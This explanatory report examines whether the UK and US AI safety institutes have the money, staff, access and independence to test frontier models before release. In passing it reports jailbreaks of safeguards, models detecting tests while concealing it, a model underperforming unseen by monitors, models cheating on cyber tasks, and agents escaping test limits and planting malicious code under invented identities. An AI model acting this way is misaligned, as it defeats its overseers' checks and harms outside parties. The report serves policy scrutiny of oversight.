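# Can government AI safety institutes test frontier models? Their capacity and independence

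## What the institutes are and what a pre-release test needs

Government AI safety institutes are small public bodies that test advanced AI models and advise their governments on the dangers. The United Kingdom and the United States set up the first two in November 2023. Both concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and try to examine them early. In a pre-release test, people outside the company that built a model evaluate it before the public can use it. Observers disagree about whether the institutes have the money, staff, access and independence to do this properly.

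### Origins, names and place in government

The British institute came out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Rishi Sunak's government turned an existing taskforce on frontier AI into a permanent AI Safety Institute, arguing that companies should not be the only ones checking their own products. Several leading developers agreed at the summit to let governments test their models before release. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to ministers. The government said at the founding that the institute would not be a regulator.

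The American institute originated in an executive order President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened. The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute that same week and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency best known for measurement and technical standards. NIST has no regulatory role, as Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) explains, and a year after the institute was founded, industry groups were still pressing Congress to make it permanent.

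President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The institute survived, but with a new name and task. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the US government's main point of contact for companies that want their commercial AI systems tested. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Morales, 2026) reports that agencies were told to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", which probably led to the latest name change. It has also become less clear who runs the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that Lutnick had invited two White House officials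 to co-manage it, and that three of its senior people would move to the White House.

### The steps of a pre-release test

A pre-release test begins with an agreement, because neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a model. The US institute announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024 (Reuters, *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing*, 2024). Each was a memorandum of understanding that would give the institute access to the company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson (2024) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that such memorandums are not legally binding.

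On 5 May 2026 the US centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that Anthropic and OpenAI remained partners under updated memorandums. Meta and Nvidia, which also develop frontier models, appear in neither announcement. So at this stage an institute needs legal authority or, where its government lacks it, the company's goodwill. Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone can download their parameters and run them. The US centre has assessed several Chinese ones without asking permission, but only after release, when nobody can recall them.

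Once the two sides have signed, the form of access the developer gives evaluators limits what they can learn. Most models have safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. When a model refuses a task, an evaluator cannot tell whether it could have done it. Evaluators therefore need a version without safeguards to measure what the model can do, and the version customers will get to measure how well the safeguards hold. Both measurements matter because outsiders regularly find "jailbreaks", techniques for getting round the safeguards. According to NIST, developers "frequently" supply the US centre with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. Time is scarce, and two days with a nearly finished model are enough to run automated question sets but far too few for experts to probe it by hand.

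No team can test for everything, so evaluators choose which risks to examine. The usual ones are help with cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot stop it. For weapons, governments have classified knowledge that companies mostly lack. A company's biologists can tell whether an answer is correct, but perhaps only officials with security clearances can tell whether it would remove the obstacle that stalled a real weapons programme. The US centre draws on such people through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies, and its 2026 agreements allow testing in classified environments. Testing for loss of control instead requires researchers who know how developers train models and how a model might behave differently when it detects a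 test.

Much of the labour goes into elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. A model asked once, in plain words, to break into a test network may well fail. The same model may succeed if it has a command line, a planning routine, notes on its earlier failures and a hundred attempts. A patient attacker would give it this help, so a test that doesn't gives false reassurance. Elicitation takes skilled engineers, whom AI companies also want to hire, and computing power, which costs money for every attempt. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised technical staff to work alongside government evaluators and "a significant compute allocation" for their tests. That would ease the shortage, but it would also mean that a government examines a company partly with the company's own staff and computers.

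The evaluators then compare the result with what earlier models, existing tools, or people working without AI can usually do. This lets them estimate the uplift, meaning how much more somebody can do with the model than without it. Such a comparison was central to a dispute in June 2026. Amazon researchers had found a way round the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. It reported that several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The comparison made what had looked like evidence of a dangerous model seem routine. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, at a time when one of its products was off the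 market.

Comparison requires past results and staff who are good at statistics, and the methods are still unsettled. The US centre published its draft guide to measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), only on 24 November 2026 and is taking comments until February 2027.

Next, the evaluators report to the developer, who can fix the problems they found and send back a new version. After the Amazon finding, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and the US centre tested the safeguards before and after the change. This step also takes time on both sides, so a problem reported on launch day will rarely change the launch.

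The developer ordinarily then decides whether to release the model, because neither institute has the legal authority to block a release. A bad result can still persuade or embarrass the company, or alarm a minister.

The last step is publishing the results. Developers often summarise outside tests in a system card, the document in which they report a model's tests and risks at release. The institutes have sometimes published their own reports, including one on a joint US-UK pre-release test in 2024. A developer may object to such a report to protect its trade secrets, and the institute's own government may also object. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 American agreements did not provide for public transparency.

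### Executive Order 14409 and its framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump made voluntary testing more formal through Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Two months earlier Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and officials had begun to treat frontier models as a security problem. The order has two main parts that concern testing.

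One is a classified benchmarking process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. Trump gave the job to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies must consult officials including the commerce secretary, who acts through the head of NIST. The order does not mention the US centre, and it does not cover biological weapons, chemical weapons or loss of control.

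The other part is a voluntary framework. A developer may ask the government whether a model counts as covered, and may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. This is looser than the usual summary, "30 days before release". Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer who offers three has complied. The period also ends when partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. A further clause rules out reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

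The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, says the arrangement could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that the order provided no new money. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors because they do not depend on money from the developers.

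Outsiders cannot check whether the framework deals with any of this. A White House official said it was complete by the deadline at the start of August (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). A day later, three people familiar with the discussions said only participating companies would see the details (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026) and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed questions outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers. No report of its publication had surfaced by early December.

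There is still dispute over how voluntary the system is, because of what happened after Trump signed the order. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. The US government and the UK institute had both spent time attacking Fable's safeguards before the release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). On 12 June, ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department responded to the Amazon finding with export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In the meantime, OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It launched the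 model broadly only after getting what Axios called a "green light".

Conner, who also wrote Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only, since every developer has now seen what can happen to a company that displeases the administration. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the political right, takes much the same view. The government's legal position is weaker than this suggests. An analysis in Just Security holds that mandatory preclearance would need authority from an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt without it. An essay in the Harvard Law Review finds that export-control law does not easily fit the action against Anthropic, partly because the administration had rescinded the rule that would have created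 a control category for model weights.

The institutes' work had little to do with the outcome. Months of cooperation and weeks of testing did not prevent the shutdown, and no failed test triggered it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes a decision made without a formal testing process or agreed thresholds. The US government can evidently stop a model, at least for a few weeks, but that power is held above the US centre and has no fixed connection to what the centre's evaluators find. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for a codified review process to replace case-by-case decisions.

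### Three checks

The steps of a test suggest three things to check about each institute: its resources, its tests and its independence.

An institute meets the resource requirement if it can fully test every frontier model that developers offer it, within the time they allow, using mainly its own engineers and computing power. Its funding should also last beyond a single budget and a single minister's support. A large budget is not enough if the institute cannot hire the people who do elicitation.

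Pre-release tests succeed if evaluators get models early, with and without safeguards, and find problems the developer missed that lead to changes, such as a repaired safeguard or a postponed launch. The number of completed evaluations cannot show this, because a shallow test counts the same as a thorough one.

An institute needs to be independent of both developers and its own government, and it may well be independent of one but not the other. It is independent of developers if it can report a damaging result without losing access to the next model, and if its staff have no stake in the companies they examine. It is independent of its government if its evaluators can reach conclusions that ministers or the White House would prefer not to hear, and can publish them unless secrecy is truly necessary.

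## How to judge resources: money, staff and pay

Critics have said almost since the American institute was founded that it has too little money for its job. For the 2024 fiscal year, Congress gave NIST $10 million to set up the institute but cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10%, according to Robusto's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, a memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In May 2024 NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told a House committee that the cut had led the agency to freeze hiring, take on fewer students and postdoctoral researchers, and scale back some programmes (Taylor, 2024, *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*).

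NIST's buildings were also decaying, as the Washington Post had reported that March. At the hearing, Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the repair backlog was damaging morale and putting some staff in danger. Frank Lucas, the Republican chair, worried that new duties would draw a small agency away from its core work.

Most of this weakened NIST in general and had little to do with AI testing. A leaking roof can ruin a delicate physical measurement, but evaluating an AI model mainly requires a computer, a secure connection and access to the model. The hiring freeze was more serious because the institute was new and still had to find its engineers.

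NIST asked for $47.7 million more for its AI work in 2025. The request covered research, standards and guidelines as well as testing, so evaluators would have received only part of it. More than 90 organisations supported it, including OpenAI and the American Civil Liberties Union. The Senate's appropriations committee agreed to it in full, but the House proposed giving NIST $83.5 million less overall than it had asked for. The institute's own share was still $10 million in mid-2025, according to *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists.

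### The American figures

Published figures for the US centre's current annual budget range from $10 million to $15 million, and the difference comes from a loan. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the year's budget at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across the federal government. In August, Gold's CNN article *‘It feels like early COVID’* put it at less than $15 million. An Associated Press story of 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), gives $10 million a year. The $10 million figure is now probably the best one, because the loan covered the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, and the 2026 fiscal year ended on 30 September.

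Gold puts the centre's staff at roughly 30, and $10 million may not cover them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that a technical employee costs the centre about $350,000 a year, including $195,200 in salary and the rest in overheads. Thirty such employees would cost $10.5 million, before any spending on computing. That total is somewhat too high, because IFP applies the same senior salary to everyone, including administrators. Even so, very little can be left for the repeated attempts that elicitation requires.

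Besides testing models, the 30 employees write guidance and standards, follow AI development abroad and deal with companies. The centre has agreements with five developers, so even if all 30 worked only on testing, there would be six people for each developer.

NIST could find more money for the centre without waiting for Congress. Its main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and IFP says NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over roughly 70% of that. Raising the centre's budget from $10 million to $26 million, the cost of IFP's cheaper plan, would take about 2% of the flexible part. Other NIST laboratories would lose that money, and they have repairs to pay for. But because the sum is so small, the centre's low budget now looks like a choice by Congress and the Commerce Department.

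### The British figures

The UK AI Security Institute's initial funding was £100 million, according to FAS. The institute now advertises £66 million per financial year on its website, which was correct for 2025/26. Its parent department, DSIT, plans to give it £60 million in each of the four following years, which the department describes as enough to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). This is a cut of 9% before inflation, while the department's total research budget is due to grow in real terms.

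Ministers then changed their minds. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute on 24 October, and the chancellor included it in the Budget four days later. It is unclear how many years the money has to last. If the institute spends it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year. If the money has to last a decade, it will do little more than undo the cut and cover some inflation.

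The Budget may also have made recruiting harder for the institute, because it funds two bodies that will presumably want to hire the same kind of engineer. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that escape their intended controls, and £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

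ABC News puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times the American one. Both ratios are right, but for different budget figures. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, £60 million is about $80 million, or eight times $10 million. Transformer's ratio fits the older British figure of £66 million, about $88 million, compared with an American figure of $15 million that includes the loan.

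Headcounts also need care, because they depend on which staff are counted. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, a June 2026 advertisement for a new director, mentions approximately 200 staff, over 100 of them technical. Gold's statement that the British have three times the staff is therefore true only of technical staff, and they have more than six times as many in total.

The budgets are much closer per employee than in total. The UK institute has about $400,000 a year for each employee, and the US centre has between $330,000 and $500,000, depending on the loan. The UK institute also gives some of its money to outside researchers as grants. Its larger budget mainly pays for more staff, which matters when several companies offer models for testing in the same month.

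The British team has one large advantage outside its budget, priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion. These are most useful for testing open-weight models and running the institute's own experiments. A company's unreleased model normally stays on the company's machines, so public computers don't speed up attempts to test it.

British funding is also planned further ahead, to March 2030, while the US centre depends on yearly decisions in Congress. But the British funding isn't guaranteed. DSIT calls its figures "a guide", and the department has apparently been reorganised. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a September letter from the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to the AI minister, places the minister in the Cabinet Office and a "Department for Business, Innovation Science and Trade".

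### Pay, hiring and departures

Most offers at the UK's AI Security Institute fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its *Expression of Interest - Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*. These figures include a technical allowance on top of the normal salary. At the highest level, the base is £76,475 and the allowance is £68,525, which nearly doubles the pay. The director's salary starts at £100,000, so the director could earn less than many of the institute's engineers.

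The top British offer is worth about $195,000, almost the same as the $195,200 that IFP uses for the American centre. IFP's figure is the highest step of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. IFP thinks senior researchers and team leaders will need more, and NIST has special authority to pay it. Since the two governments offer similar money, pay cannot explain why the British institute has over 100 technical staff and the American centre has about 30 staff in total. The number of posts each government has funded is a better explanation.

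Companies pay far more than the British institute does. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages. A package of $2 million is about ten times the institute's highest ordinary salary, a gap too large for any allowance to close. The institute instead offers early access to models from several companies, direct influence on government, and research without pressure to ship a product. These evidently attract some people, because the technical team had grown to over 100 by the time DSIT (2026) published the annual report in July. They may appeal less to someone with a mortgage and a family, or to the few people who have led elicitation at a large laboratory.

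Keeping senior people is a problem in both countries. The US centre lost two directors in 2026, one after four days and the other after a few months, and the head of NIST has since filled in. In July Transformer named Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, as an example of the centre's strong talent, but by August Gold described him as "previously" its senior technical adviser. If three more senior people move to the White House, as Reuters relayed, the centre will lose about a tenth of its staff.

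Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the London institute, announced in *Reflections on AISI* a return to California for family reasons and a plan to start a nonprofit. Irving also called the institute a favourite job so far, which doesn't suggest an unhappy workplace. When the institute advertised the director's post in June, it had only an interim director. A few departures are not enough to measure turnover, but a team of 30 has few spare experts and can absorb a loss less easily than a team of 200.

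### Why company revenue is a poor yardstick

Critics often compare the institutes' budgets with the money in the AI industry. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported. That is about $7.7 million an hour, so the company took in the equivalent of the US centre's $15 million, the higher of the two budget figures, in just under two hours.

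This comparison makes the centre look very small, but it is a poor guide to what testing costs. Revenue grows with the number of customers, and a model is no harder to test when a hundred million people use it than when a thousand do. The cost of testing depends on how many models arrive, how many risks the evaluators examine, and how many attempts and hours of skilled work each risk requires. Evaluators do not have to pay for training, because the developer has already done so. FAS cites an estimate that a secure government cluster for evaluating frontier models would need 128 to 512 advanced chips, while Meta used 16,000 to train Llama 3.1, its large 2024 model. Evaluations of agents that work for hours have surely become more expensive since, though they still cost far less than training.

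Revenue does matter through wages, since a company that earns billions can offer an engineer millions.

### What a larger US centre would cost

Costed plans are a better guide than revenue, since their authors had to say what the money would pay for.

| Plan | Cost per year | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| US centre, late 2026 | About $10 million | Roughly 30 staff |
| IFP, limited version | $26 million | Basic evaluations for the main security risks, baseline standards |
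| White House request for 2027 | $27 million | Rapid testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models |
| IFP, equipped version | $84 million | Every relevant task in the administration's AI Action Plan |
| FAS | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | 80–150 technical staff, a secure computing site, emergency advice to the president |

IFP estimated how many people the centre would need for each task the administration has given it. In the $84 million version of the estimate, developing evaluations and standards is the largest item, at $24.6 million. Running the evaluations and monitoring the field would cost another $13.7 million. Computing comes to 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or roughly $6 million, which seems low for a centre that wants to give each model many long attempts at a task.

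IFP says its $84 million total is similar to those of peer organisations. But it used the UK institute's staffing to check its estimates, so the similarity isn't independent evidence that the amount is right.

The FAS plan has high set-up costs because of security. Some tests require the model's parameters, and a government building that held them would be an obvious target for foreign spies. FAS therefore wants a computing site that is cut off from outside networks and can withstand attacks by other states. Until developers agree to hand over their parameters, a good part of this money would pay for an unused site. But FAS is right that such a site takes years to build, so it couldn't be set up quickly in an emergency.

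The White House requested $27 million, which is close to IFP's limited version. IFP points out that officials prepared the request before the release of Mythos, when cyber risk looked less urgent. The House may grant less, since its appropriators had set a $20 million ceiling by July.

### Could a small team be enough?

Some would reply that it could, if the centre tested only for the few dangers where a government knows more than a company. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, gave Gold the example of testing whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. Companies and nonprofits already run general tests of ability, and both versions of IFP's plan assign few people to those. For weapons, the TRAINS Taskforce already gives the centre experts from other agencies. FAS wants a far bigger centre but credits the existing one with consistently rigorous evaluations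 despite its low funding.

IFP adds that most of the work comes at the start. Once engineers have built a set of tests, it says, they can move on to running them, and the tests can be used for many years before they need major updates. This is the weakest part of the case, because models have improved so quickly that a hard test may become easy within months. A test that every new model passes no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones, so the centre would need to keep engineers who can build new tests.

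A narrow list can also leave out a serious risk. IFP's examples for the limited centre are weapons, cyber vulnerabilities, and Chinese propaganda and hidden backdoors, but not loss of control. The Commons committee's letter recounts that in July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Specialists who can test for loss of control are among the hardest people for a government to hire.

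The argument that a small team is enough is still reasonable for weapons and cyberattacks. But the cheapest such team anyone has costed, in IFP's proposal, would need $26 million a year. The centre has well under half of that, and too few people to test several developers' models at once.

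## How to judge the tests: access, time and findings

An outside test is useful if it reveals something the developer did not know, early enough for the developer or a government to act on it. In the institutes' first year, whether tests did this depended mostly on what the companies would let evaluators see.

### The first tests, 2023 and 2024

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised Rishi Sunak "early or priority access" to their models in 2023, before anyone had worked out what the phrase meant. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), the talks that followed were strained, and the companies refused when British officials asked for the models' parameters. The officials dropped the request, which they privately admitted had been a mistake.

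The evaluators settled for connecting to the models on the companies' computers. The companies agreed not to log these sessions, because researchers worried that staff who watched the tests could adjust a model to pass them. In return, the evaluators entered nothing classified. They asked about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, reasoning that a model able to plan advanced experiments with a harmless virus could also plan them with a dangerous one.

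By January 2025 the UK institute (AISI) had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It ran the Claude and o1 tests jointly with its American counterpart and published the results in November and December 2024. On software tasks that might speed up AI research, the Claude model did better than any other the two institutes had tested. Evaluators could routinely get round its safeguards. Two people told TIME that the Gemini test found no significant new risks.

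These were real findings, but the institute often did not disclose whether a company had acted on them. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told TIME that evaluations could not confidently rule out all risks. He thought some of the necessary experiments could only happen inside the companies, at least with the access the institute then had.

### American tests of Chinese models

The US centre's most detailed public reports are about Chinese open-weight models, which it can test without asking anyone. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (three from OpenAI, one from Anthropic) on 19 benchmarks (sets of test questions and tasks). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The gap in safeguards was far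 larger. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. The evaluation was useful to businesses choosing a model, but it came about eight months after DeepSeek released R1, the oldest of the three.

The centre was much faster with GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old. Z.ai had rated the model's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But the centre found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software benchmark, whose tasks could not have leaked into the model's training data.

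That benchmark tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%, but the two models were within two points of each other on three public mathematics tests. The centre's work on its own benchmarks was therefore useful, because the public tests alone would not have shown the gap.

Z.ai had published no results for cyberattacks or safeguards, so the centre's figures filled a gap there too. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing an attack on flawed software. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models. But the centre scored those answers for compliance and detail, not accuracy, so the public report does not show whether they would help anyone build a weapon. The centre also tested the model with its trained-in refusals in place, although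 anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove them.

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had opened the model to users on 16 July and planned to release its parameters by 27 July. The institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have withheld the parameters.

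In that week, the evaluators ran one simulated network attack and one public benchmark, ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the benchmark, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, which is running code of the attacker's choice. The strongest models reached that stage on about 20 of the 41 flaws. The safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting either test.

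### British tests of American models

The simulated network came from the UK institute, which calls it "The Last Ones". It is a 32-step attack on a company's computers that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network. The UK institute has run many of the leading models through it, with ten attempts each:

| Model | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|
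| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1, later 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 |

The first two results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which also reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level tasks. No model could solve any of these tasks before April 2025. The May result comes from Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. OpenAI published the GPT results in its system cards.

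With only ten attempts each, luck alone would produce a gap as wide as two against seven about once in 14 comparisons if GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally good. The simulation is also easier than a real attack, because nobody defends the network and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concludes only that these models can attack small, weakly defended companies once they have access to the network.

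Developers run similar simulations themselves, and in OpenAI's, GPT-5.5 also did better than earlier models. So OpenAI probably learned little about its own model from the British results. Governments learn more from them, because one evaluator ran the same test on competing companies' models. A developer cannot easily run that test on a rival's unreleased model.

### Which institute found weaknesses

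Attacks on safeguards have produced the clearest cases of an institute finding something a developer had missed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds in which the UK institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI fixed them. In every round, often within hours, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks, which are techniques that work on many forbidden requests without adjustment.

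OpenAI's automated search for such jailbreaks had already used computing time equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip. The British evaluators had help that real attackers lack, including live information about what the safeguards had flagged, so an outsider would probably have needed longer. The institute's work changed the product but did not make the safeguards secure. OpenAI worked to fix each reported jailbreak, then launched on 9 July 2026, though the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

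Transformer observed that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre. OpenAI's card supports this, as its sections on outside tests of biology, cyber abilities and safeguards credit the UK institute and private organisations but not the US centre.

The US centre may still test models before release, since OpenAI's card for the previous model, GPT-5.5, describes tests by both institutes. OpenAI gave the US centre the launch version and a version that refused fewer requests. Working with other agencies, the centre examined whether the model could help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security, and found no broad increase in help over an earlier GPT-5 model without refusals. Its experts saw a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex in cyber tasks.

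A result like that is useful to a government, but it will never appear in a list of vulnerabilities. The centre may also have classified findings that it cannot publish. But on the public record, only the UK institute has repeatedly found weaknesses that a developer then fixed.

### How long a test takes

The GLM-5.2 assessment gives a rough idea of how much time a test needs. The US centre finished it on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and published it on 17 July. Executive Order 14409 allows at most 30 days, so a 22-day test would leave only eight for the developer to fix the problems the evaluators found and for the evaluators to check the fixes, which is tight. The private testers who attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards for OpenAI got access on 3 June, 36 days before the launch.

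The testing firm Artificial Analysis counted four Google model releases in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026. Testing each model for 22 days would take a single team 88 days. To finish in 49 days, the US centre would need nearly two teams working without a break on Google's models alone, and it has agreements with four other developers.

The GLM-5.2 test is an imperfect guide because it took place after release. The centre could download the model and start at once, without waiting for a developer to set up access or send a version with fewer safeguards. But it had to run the model on its own servers, which takes time, and it may not have been in a hurry. Closely related models also don't all need a full test. An institute can work faster if it tests less. The Kimi K3 evaluation took seven days but covered only two cyber tests, while the GLM-5.2 evaluation covered nine benchmarks of ability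 as well as safeguards and security.

### What more money would not fix

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK institute test it first. This was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to the Financial Times report cited in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave comparable American organisations access and has not explained the difference.

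A year earlier, the company had described unusually deep cooperation (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Government researchers received models at several stages of development and internal security information. When the UK institute lost this access, it still had the same engineers and a far larger budget than its American counterpart.

Developers can also limit a test in less visible ways. The UK institute could read GPT-5.6 Sol's full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out while it works, but not that of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. So it could not reliably tell whether the new model was more or less likely than the earlier two to sabotage safety research.

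Getting a model to perform at its best, known as elicitation, depends partly on money. The UK institute let models read and write up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) in each attempt at its simulated network, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. A larger budget would raise that limit. Elicitation also depends on the evaluator's technique. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it. CAISI also acknowledges that its scores on a well-known software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in the prompt, the tools and the token limit. A low score may therefore reflect the evaluator's technique more than the model's ability.

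Models increasingly detect that they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites British tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. A model that behaves well because it detects a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

This matters most for tests of loss of control, which try to measure what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. The UK institute found no confirmed case of GPT-5.6 Sol sabotaging safety research unprompted, but it treats that result with caution for this reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's newer model, when instructed to underperform in a test, could do so without monitors noticing. Apollo Research (2026), a private evaluator, argues that outsiders now need to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers, but governments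 can't buy that access if the developer won't grant it.

Cheating by models also slows the work. The UK institute gave five American models 475 attempts each at its cyber tasks, and the models broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of attempts, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Evaluators have to check the records by hand so that a stolen answer does not count as skill. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that faster releases may leave too little time for these checks. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, found so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that it did not consider its main measurement of the model reliable.

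In late July 2026, AI agents in the institute's own tests affected people outside the tests. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Ticong reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 attempts, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it. That person rejected the code, and the institute knows of no harm. More staff might have noticed the problem sooner, but the episode also shows that realistic tests of capable agents are dangerous in themselves. By October the institute had tightened its security.

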